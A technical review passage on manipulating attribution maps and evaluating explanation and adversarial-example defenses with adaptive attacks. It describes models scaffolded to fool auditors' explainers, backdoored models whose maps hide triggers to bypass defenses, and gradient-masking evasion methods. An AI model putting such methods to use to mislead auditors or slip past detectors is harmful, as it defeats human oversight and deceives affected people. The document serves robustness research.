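# Evaluating attribution defenses against adaptive attackers

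## Attribution maps, their manipulation and the adaptive attacker

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The parts might be the pixels or regions of a photograph, or the fields of a loan application, such as income or age. Together, the scores form an attribution map, which many authors call a saliency map when the input is an image. Developers use the maps to debug models. In a well-known case, recounted in Noppel's (2026) doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognized horses by a horse photographer's watermark. Auditors use attribution maps to check whether a model relies on race or gender. Both the EU's data-protection regulation and its AI Act call for explanations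 of automated decisions.

Relying on an attribution map assumes that it tracks what the model does. In 2019 Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, that a slight change to an image can substantially change its map while the predicted class stays the same. Other researchers soon got similar results by changing the model. Defenses followed within months. A defense that withstands the attacks of 2019 may still fail against an attacker who has read its description, and this difference between existing and adaptive attacks matters for nearly every robustness claim in the field.

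### Four ways to compute a map

Here, $f(x)$ is a model's score for its predicted class on an input $x$ with $n$ features, and $g(f,x)$ is the attribution map. The notation comes from *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers.

Gradient saliency is the simplest method:

$$g(f,x)=\nabla_x f(x).$$

Each score is the rate at which the prediction changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman adapted the idea to deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), taking absolute values and keeping the largest across each pixel's color channels. The gradient describes the whole decision surface of a linear model, but Noppel warns that in a deep network it is noisy and scattered, like rough terrain with steep edges.

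Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), looks beyond the immediate neighborhood of $x$. The user picks a baseline input $b$, for instance a black image, and computes

$$g_i(f,x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients scores a feature by averaging the gradient of $f$ with respect to that feature along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, then multiplying by the change in the feature's value from $b$ to $x$. If $f$ is differentiable, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, a property called completeness.

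LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It is a perturbation explainer, a method that queries a model on altered copies of an input and computes attributions from the answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to approximate any classifier locally with an interpretable model. On an image, the method first cuts the picture into $m$ segments. It then makes copies with some of the segments grayed out, records the model's score for the original class on each copy, and fits a simple model to those scores. If $s\in\{0,1\}^m$ marks the segments that a copy $z_s$ keeps, the linear version of the fit is

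$$\min_{w_0,w}\ \sum_s \pi_x(z_s)\,\big(f(z_s)-w_0-w^\top s\big)^2+\Omega(w),$$

where $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to $x$ and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated fits. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution of segment $i$: roughly, how much its presence raises the prediction for pictures near this one. Noppel puts LIME's default at about 2,000 queries per explanation.

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $N$ be the set of all features. Then

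$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The score $\phi_i$ is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the same interpretation.

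With 30 features the sum already has more than 500 million terms, so Lundberg and Lee proposed an approximation, KernelSHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It samples sets of features and solves a regression, which *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) presents in essentially this form:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Big[\big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\big)^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset).$$

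This is LIME's regression with the sampling weights $p$ chosen so that the solution is the Shapley value. To estimate $v(S)$, KernelSHAP must fill in the features outside $S$, and it assumes that features are independent when it does so. Its queries can therefore describe unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, and a model's owner can exploit this.

### Two manipulation problems

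In an input manipulation the model stays fixed and the attacker replaces $x$ with a nearby $x'$ such that

$$f(x')\approx f(x)\quad\text{while}\quad g(f,x')\ \text{is far from}\ g(f,x).$$

Written as a search problem, with $d$ a distance between maps and $\epsilon$ a limit on the change to any one feature, the attacker wants

$$\max_{x'}\ d\big(g(f,x),g(f,x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

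with the extra condition that the predicted class must not change. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, give a medical example. An attacker alters a CT image so that the diagnosis stands but the highlighted region moves, and the radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place.

In a model manipulation the inputs stay fixed and the attacker replaces $f$ with $f'$ such that, for real data $x$,

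$$f'(x)\approx f(x)\quad\text{while}\quad g(f',x)\ \text{is far from}\ g(f,x).$$

Baniecki and Biecek distinguish attacks that change the attribution maps for every input from attacks that change the map for at least one. Changing one map is enough to hide a single embarrassing decision.

A one-dimensional toy model shows how either is possible. Take $f(x)=x$, whose gradient is 1 everywhere, and replace it with $f'(x)=x+0.001\sin(5000x)$. The two functions never differ by more than 0.001, but the gradient of $f'$ is $1+5\cos(5000x)$, which swings between $-4$ and $6$. Replacing $f$ with $f'$ is a model manipulation. It also makes input manipulation easy, because on $f'$ moving from $x=0$ to $x\approx 0.0006$ flips the gradient from $6$ to $-4$ and changes the prediction by only 0.0006. Real networks have such ripples in thousands of dimensions even when nobody has deliberately added them.

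The restriction to "real data" in the second problem matters because if $f'$ equaled $f$ on every conceivable input, all four methods would return the same map for both, apart from sampling noise. This is one of the founding axioms of Integrated Gradients, called implementation invariance. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it as identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks. An attacker who controls only the model must therefore put the difference between $f'$ and $f$ where ordinary testing misses it, either in small ripples or on inputs that never occur in practice.

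Completeness gives limited protection against manipulation because it fixes only the sum of the attribution scores, not how that sum is divided among the features. For example, scores of 0.5 for race, 0.1 for income and 0.1 for age have the same sum as scores of 0 for race, 0.4 for income and 0.3 for age.

### Who the attacker is

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success. In *SoK*, a systematization of knowledge about attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) sort the literature into three threat models, in which the attacker manipulates the input, the model or the whole system.

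In input manipulation, the attacker either submits the input or intercepts it on its way to the model. Usually, the change must be one that a person would not notice. In some scenarios, the attacker controls only a patch of the image or must find one change that works on many inputs. Pachl and colleagues mainly consider developers and malicious insiders, since crafting such inputs typically requires the model's parameters. They expect end users to manage it only if they gain sufficient access. That fits attacks that use gradients, but Baniecki and Biecek also list attacks on image classifiers that use genetic algorithms and treat the model as a black box, so the range of possible attackers is probably wider.

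Model manipulation suits a company that trains models on contract, or someone who offers a doctored model for download. The customer will test the product before using it. Noppel and Wressnegger therefore require the manipulated model to pass one of two checks. It may have nearly the accuracy of an honestly trained model,

$$\mathrm{acc}(f)-\mathrm{acc}(f')\le\epsilon,$$

or it must agree with the original on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, mistakes included. The accuracy check is the easier one to pass, and often the only one a customer can run, since the customer has no honest copy for comparison.

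An attacker might also reach the model indirectly by poisoning its training data. Noppel now counts this as a fourth threat model, though there is little evidence that it works against attributions. An attack in a Master's thesis from his group succeeded in some settings by optimizing every training batch, but a different graphics card or batch order was enough to prevent it.

The attacker in a system manipulation is the operator. A bank that wants to hide a biased credit model controls the model, the explainer and the screen that shows the customer both outputs. It can leave the biased predictions untouched and compute the explanation from a different, fair-looking model. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a version where the operator trains several unbiased stand-ins and, for each customer, explains the one whose prediction is closest to the biased model's. Merrer and Trédan studied a similar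 remote service, and Baniecki and Biecek report that the experiments in that study showed users would need an impractically large number of queries to detect the manipulation.

Whether a defense can matter depends on who runs the explainer. If the operator runs it, a more robust explainer doesn't help, because the operator can choose not to use it. It does matter if an outside auditor runs LIME or KernelSHAP on the operator's model. The 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues belongs to this second setting. The operator gives the auditor a scaffolded model, which behaves one way on realistic inputs and another on the artificial inputs an explainer sends. Noppel and Wressnegger classify this attack as system manipulation, but in the audit scenario the attacker needs to control only the model.

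Defenders also have to choose which attacker they care about most. A method that keeps maps stable under small input changes hinders an attacker who wants to alter the map without changing the prediction, but it helps one who wants to change the prediction and avoid suspicion by keeping the map the same. Noppel and Wressnegger regard the extent of such conflicts as an open research question.

### Static and adaptive attacks

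A static attack is designed without regard to the defense under test, usually because the attack predates it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense in order to defeat it. This distinction is separate from how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker may know every weight of a network and still target plain gradient saliency, unaware that the victim averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input.

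Suppose a defense replaces the map $g$ with a defended map $g_D$, and the threat model allows the attacker a set $A(x)$ of altered inputs. A claim of robustness is a claim about the worst case,

$$M=\max_{x'\in A(x)} d\big(g_D(f,x),\,g_D(f,x')\big).$$

A static attack tests the defense on one input, $x_s$, found by maximizing the change in the old map $g$. The change in $g_D$ at $x_s$ is a lower bound on $M$. A large change shows that the defense has failed, but a small one could mean either that $M$ is small or that the search missed inputs where $g_D$ changes much more. An adaptive attack also gives only a lower bound on $M$, but its search tries to maximize the change in $g_D$ itself. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change an attribution by more than a stated amount.

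Averaging several attribution methods can appear to be a strong defense when the attacker targets only one of them. Baniecki and Biecek reproduce an example from Rieger and Hansen in which an attacker redraws one method's map but the average of several methods barely changes, which they attribute to the attack targeting a single method. If one map out of $k$ shifts and the others stay the same, the average shifts by only $1/k$ as much, and this would hold for almost any set of methods. An attacker who knows about the averaging would target the average itself. If each method is differentiable, so is their mean, and the same kind of search applies, though experiments are needed to determine whether it succeeds. Noppel and Wressnegger note that attacks generally do not transfer from one explanation method to another, except between methods of the same family or when the attacks are built to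 transfer.

Some attackers have used such knowledge against defenses that rely on attribution maps. Februus is a defense against backdoors, hidden patterns in an input that trigger a prediction of the attacker's choosing. It finds the pattern with GradCAM, an attribution method that combines a network's internal activation maps. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger trained models whose attribution maps disguise the pattern, and Noppel reports that these models bypassed Februus and a similar defense, SentiNet. Februus would have seemed to work if tested against an ordinary backdoor, which isn't designed to disguise the pattern in the map.

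Real attackers sometimes never learn which defense is in place, and a static test is then decent evidence against those who run old attack code unchanged. But it is risky to assume this ignorance for published defenses, and riskier for audits, where the operator under audit may well know the procedure in advance. Noppel argues more generally that compressing a network into a few importance scores takes heuristics, which anyone who knows them can exploit.

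### Which attacks the defenses answer

Baniecki and Biecek list 21 works on defending explanations and match them with attacks. Three have no match, and one of those three is a user study of whether manipulated explanations deceive people (many were deceived). That leaves 18. A recount by attack gives the following:

| Attack matched with the defense | Number of defenses |
|---|---|
| Both Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) | 5 |
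| Ghorbani and colleagues, without Dombrowski and colleagues | 3 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, without Ghorbani and colleagues | 3 |
| Slack and colleagues (2020), on LIME and SHAP | 5 |
| Slack and colleagues, on counterfactual explanations | 2 |
| None | 3 |

Sixteen of the 18 defenses therefore point to one or more of three papers from 2019 and 2020. The other two concern counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the decision to change, and so are not attribution maps. The survey lists 25 attacks, but only seven of them appear in its list of defenses. Baniecki and Biecek name backdoors, data poisoning and attacks on language models among the threats that no defense clearly addresses.

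These counts are an incomplete record of the attacks each defense was tested against. The survey lists at most two attacks per defense, omits others for brevity, and describes those it lists as "potentially addressed". Some defense papers may include an adaptive attack that the table omits. The pairings do show which attacks the field has used as reference points, and nearly all of these are older than the defenses they are paired with.

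How hard a test was depends on more than the attack's age. If a defense retrains the network, a researcher can rerun the 2019 search procedure on the retrained network, following its gradients. That is a harder test than reusing altered images made for the old network, although the procedure still takes no account of how the retraining changed those gradients. The survey's table does not distinguish between these two tests.

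## How defenses against adversarial examples were broken

Researchers tried to protect predictions for several years before they tried to protect attribution maps, and they have re-tested those older defenses far more often. The threat is the adversarial example, an input $x'$ that looks the same as a natural input $x$ but that the model misclassifies. Attackers usually search for one by following the model's own gradients. In projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used method, the attacker repeats the step

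$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i,y))\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss that grows as the model moves away from the correct label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}$ pulls the result back to within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a weak attack makes it look too high. The usual test sets are MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which consists of small color photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10 the customary limit is $\epsilon=8/255$, about 0.031, so each color value may move by 8 steps out of 255.

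### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to train a network twice. The first network turns its raw class scores $Z(x)$, called logits, into probabilities after dividing them by a "temperature" $T$:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(Z(x)/T\big).$$

A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, again at temperature $T$. Its owner sets $T$ back to 1 before putting it into use. The method was meant to produce a smoother model whose small gradients would give an attacker little to follow. It appeared to work, cutting the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped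 the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack.

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the original attack had failed. A network trained at $T=100$ learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. On MNIST, their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. The attack chose pixels by their effect on the logits and gave all logits equal weight, including those of classes the network was very unlikely to predict. The attack still worked on ordinary networks because they are easy to fool, but the larger logits magnified this flaw. Using the output probabilities instead would not have helped by itself, because their gradients vanish at $T=1$.

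Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again, took gradients of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then produced the class they wanted on 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded only 86% of the time on an undistilled network, though they had tuned it for distilled ones. Shortly afterwards, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change, and all three succeeded on every image. Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They built high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferred them to the distilled one.

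### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six of the ten were much weaker than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed, because the earlier tests had used weak attacks. A detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% of adversarial examples and also flagged 28% of natural images.

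An attacker who knew each detector and its parameters defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Grosse and colleagues, for instance, had retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, and the retrained network detected 98.5% of the attacks built on the original one. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm on the retrained network and succeeded every time, though they had to change the images about 10% more.

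A detector by Feinman and colleagues was harder to break. It switches off random neurons, repeats the prediction many times and flags inputs on which the predictions disagree. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks by an attacker unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner added its disagreement score to their objective, it still caught 60%. The score depended on probabilities that varied by several orders of magnitude, and gradient descent could not balance it against the rest of the objective. They then searched instead for an image that many fixed random copies of the network would all misclassify in the same way. That attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed changes about five times larger than on an undefended network, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after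 their first attempt, the detector would have been reported as withstanding an adaptive attack.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked several ensembles of defenses, including a set of detectors working together, and found them not much harder to defeat than their individual members.

### Nine defenses and their gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018. All nine were meant to resist an attacker who knows the network's weights, and none came with a proof. Seven appeared strong because of gradient masking, in which gradients are zero, noisy or misleading, so gradient-based attacks fail even though successful attacks exist. Under attack, six of the seven kept 0% to 9% accuracy when tested without additional adversarial training. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept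 55% on MNIST.

Some defenses masked gradients with operations that have no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but computed gradients through a smooth approximation of it. This reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

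Randomness has a similar effect, since a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random and reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack. They dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random draws reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to clean the image, and gradients shrink to nothing over the model's long chain of computations. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9% when attackers approximated those gradients.

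Gradient masking is often visible in a defense's own results. Athalye and colleagues advise suspecting it if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, if an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, or if an attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images. Buckman and colleagues had published a result of the second kind, in which adversarial examples made for another model cut their defense's accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack left it at 80%.

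### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 the authors of nearly all new defenses tested them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether those tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, reported on every one they had chosen, and got past all thirteen. The authors of twelve confirmed the results. Seven of the defenses have accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 that allow a direct comparison:

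| Defense | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy left | Flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity (at $\epsilon=0.01$) | 48.4% | 0% | Only 10 attack steps |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | under 0.5% | A loss poorly suited to the model |
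| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | No averaging over the defense's randomness |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaging of failed attacks, not of gradients |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% | An objective that could rise without success |

The defense was not always responsible for the accuracy that remained. Mixup inference blends each input with other images before classifying it, but the underlying model was adversarially trained and scored 42.5% without any blending. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same type of network over 40% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues attribute such losses to the attack used to generate the training examples. If that attack rarely finds the worst examples, the network never learns to resist them.

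The other six defenses have to be measured differently. One assumed the attacker could change only a few pixels, and another worked on speech. Fooling either one took changes about as large as those needed to fool an undefended model. An ensemble of low-precision networks kept 1.5% accuracy under attack. A generative classifier and two detectors failed almost completely on CIFAR-10.

### The recurring mistakes

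Defenses that masked gradients were still common in 2020. One of them, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero to make gradients useless to attackers. Changing the input by 0.1% can make the loss jump. The gradient at a single point doesn't reflect these jumps, so Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope of the loss by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image.

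Randomized defenses withstood attacks that accounted for the randomness across whole runs instead of at each step. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its evaluation restarted the attack many times, but each step followed the gradient for just one random set of deleted pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 such sets at each step lowered accuracy from 50% to 32%. Mixup inference made a related error in its evaluation by averaging the final images from several attacks that had each failed.

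Researchers can also test a defense by attacking the wrong part of the system. Bafna and colleagues compressed and reconstructed each image before classifying it. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change 55 pixels. However, they had built their adversarial images for the classifier alone, and the compression removed the changes. Every step of the compression was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues included it in their attack. They fooled the defended model by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model. The original claim should already have looked suspicious, because earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels can alter the digit a person sees.

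Some attacks were stopped too early. Tripling the step size of the attack on the ensemble-diversity defense cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of 10 then cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to zero after a few repetitions. The defense's original evaluation had included many attacks, but several were so similar to PGD that they could be expected to fail together.

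Finally, many detectors had only faced attackers who ignored part of what the detector measures. Roth and colleagues add noise to an input and flag it if the logits shift in an unusual way, and they claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. They had tested attacks that withstand noise. But PGD also makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, which the detector picks up. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a natural image $x_t$ from another class and minimized

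$$\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the attacked image would produce ordinary logits for the wrong class. With averaging over the noise, this fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught nothing.

Most of these repairs needed only known techniques, and the successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. But Tramèr and colleagues warn against using these attacks as templates, because one can always build a weak defense that stops a particular attack. They think an adaptive attack has to be designed by hand for each defense.

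### What lasted

Adversarial training, in the version of Madry and colleagues, is the main practical method to have come through these re-tests. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to approximate the inner maximization. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47%, which was consistent with the original claims, and found no sign of masked gradients. Cascade adversarial training, a related method, also survived, but the claims made for it were much weaker. One likely reason adversarial training held up is that it adds no encoder, random layer or detector for an attacker to work around. However, it was hard to apply to large image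 datasets, and training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

Certificates also lasted, because a correct proof about a prediction stays correct when somebody invents a better attack. Athalye and colleagues left two defenses with provable claims out of their study, so their results are not evidence against that approach. Proofs are hard to obtain for useful networks and perturbation limits, and attribution certificates have the same problem.

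### Standardized tests and current accuracy

In 2020 Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, so a new defense could no longer appear robust because its evaluation used a poor step size or stopped after ten steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to all the models it lists. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, published between 2018 and 2024.

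The best current scores are well above the 47% of 2018. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues as the state of the art. But *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a model by Wang fifth on the leaderboard and one by Bartoldson first, so the top score is presumably higher. At 70.69%, a model still misclassifies nearly three in ten images under attack, on a dataset where ordinary networks reached 95% accuracy on unaltered images years ago. Small differences between papers also need careful interpretation. For example, the robustness figures in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* come from a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks, and are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

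A standard test such as AutoAttack works best as a minimum requirement. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses, four of which had already been tested with AutoAttack. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be run directly on defenses that detect adversarial inputs, because it is not designed to evade detection. Newer tools automate some of the checks for gradient masking. *Auto-ART*, for example, compares gradient-based and gradient-free attacks before it starts the full evaluation. The same problem now affects language models. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and others re-tested language model defenses and found that adaptive attacks got past most of them.

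### Where the parallel with attributions stops

Researchers can agree on a classifier's robust accuracy because they can check its predictions against labels. An attack succeeds if, for example, it makes the classifier label a photograph of a truck "frog". Success is harder to define for attacks on attributions, which have no agreed correct value. Two methods may give different maps for the same unaltered image, and nobody can say in general which is right. Researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two maps and how large a distance counts as damage, and the same attack can succeed under one choice and fail under another.

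Attacks on attributions are also harder to run. An attacker on a prediction needs the gradient of the model's score. In gradient saliency the map is already that gradient, so an attacker who wants to change it needs second derivatives:

$$ \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero. Their class scores are made of linear pieces with zero second derivatives, so a naive attack on a gradient-based map can run into masked gradients even on an undefended network. A failed attack on such a map is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on a prediction. LIME and KernelSHAP mostly avoid this problem because they use no gradients.

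## Building an attack that takes the defense into account

To change an attribution map, an attacker needs a measure of how much the map has changed and a way to find pixel changes that increase it. Two procedures from 2017 and 2019 provide both, and many later tests reuse them. Their basic versions don't account for defenses, so a tester has to adapt them to the defense being tested and then check that the adapted attack works.

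### Scrambling a map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, built the first of the two. (The work reached a conference in 2019, which is the date most authors give.) They take the absolute value of each score and divide by the total:

$$I_i(x)=\frac{|g_i(f,x)|}{\sum_j |g_j(f,x)|}.$$

This way an attack gets no credit for making all the scores larger at once. The attacker then chooses a measure $D(x')$ of how far the map has moved. In one version, $D$ is minus the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest on the original image, so raising $D$ lowers that total. In another, $D$ is the distance the map's center of mass has moved. In a third, $D$ is the total score inside a region the attacker chooses. This third version moved the highlighted area of a truck photograph from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still predicted "trailer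 truck".

The search itself is short:

1. Start from the original image, $x_0=x$.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the image and move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $D$: $x_{p}=x_{p-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x_{p-1})\big)$.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
4. Repeat, and at the end return the image with the largest $D$ among those that still get the original class.

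The attack chooses each step without regard to the prediction and discards images whose prediction changed. Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps of size 0.5 on 512 ImageNet photographs, using SqueezeNet, a small network. With a limit of 8 out of 255, a pixel can reach its limit in 16 steps, so most of the run goes into finding a better combination of changes. They attacked gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb, but none of the three was robust to the attack.

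Even randomly raising or lowering every pixel's value by 8 pushed more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 1,000 for all three methods. But the random changes left the overall shape of the map mostly intact, and the searched attacks were much more effective.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the gap between searched and random changes with the matrix of second derivatives $H$, called the Hessian. For a small change $\delta$,

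$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta .$$

A linear model has $H=0$, so its map never changes. The simplest model with curvature is $f(x)=q(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum followed by a curved function $q$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes each of its scores by the relative amount $w^\top\delta\,q''/q'$. If the attacker picks $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, then $w^\top\delta=\epsilon\|w\|_1$. When $w$ has length 1 and spreads evenly over $d$ inputs, this equals $\epsilon\sqrt d$, or about $388\epsilon$ for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and $55\epsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 image. Random signs typically give only about $\epsilon$, whatever the size of the image. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 maps were harder to attack than ImageNet maps. The model is only a rough guide, because all its scores grow or shrink together, which leaves the normalized map $I$ the same. The normalized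 map changes only if the network has many such units and they respond differently.

### Drawing a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker a target. They opened with an image whose map spells out the words "this explanation was manipulated". If $g_t$ is the map the attacker wants and $F(x)$ is the network's vector of outputs for all classes, the attack minimizes

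$$\|g(f,x')-g_t\|^2+\gamma\,\|F(x')-F(x)\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The attack follows the gradient of this sum and, after each step, resets any pixel that has left the valid range.

This constrains the prediction more than keeping the class does. A monitor that tracks the network's confidence, or its second and third guesses, would detect almost nothing unusual. However, the loss does not limit how much the image changes. The changes were small in practice, but a tester whose threat model sets a limit $\epsilon$ has to add the pull-back step from the earlier attack.

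For the main test, Dombrowski and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images per attribution method and VGG-16, a standard image network. Each run drew two images at random, computed the map of one and tried to make the other produce it. A dog, for example, had to produce the map of a cat. They attacked six methods:

- gradient saliency, the same gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients;
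- guided backpropagation, which drops negative values on the way back through the network;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and PatternAttribution, which pass the output score back through the layers by rules of their own.

The forged maps closely resembled their targets for all six. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other network designs and on CIFAR-10. Most runs took 1,500 steps, and one of the other networks needed 4,000.

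### Why a naive attack stalls on ReLU networks

Both attacks need the gradient of the map, which for gradient saliency on a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. A two-input example shows what this does to the search. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2-1)$$

and start at $(1,\,0.99)$. The ReLU is off, so the output is 1 and the saliency is $(1,0)$, meaning that the second input has no influence. An attacker who wants to raise its score asks how the score changes as $x_2$ changes. The answer is zero, because the saliency is constant on this side of the kink at $x_2=1$. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays where it is, whether it runs for 300 steps or 300,000.

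But a successful attack is only 0.02 away. At $x_2=1.01$ the output has risen only from 1 to 1.05, while the saliency has jumped to $(1,5)$, so the second input now counts five times as much as the first. Both maps correctly describe the function at their own points. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same observation about real networks and conclude that the network, not the attribution method, is fragile.

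The remedy is to replace ReLU during the search with a smooth function of nearly the same shape, called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. Its slope is $\sigma(\beta z)=1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which climbs gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. In the example, the score of the second input becomes $5\sigma(\beta(x_2-1))$, and its derivative is

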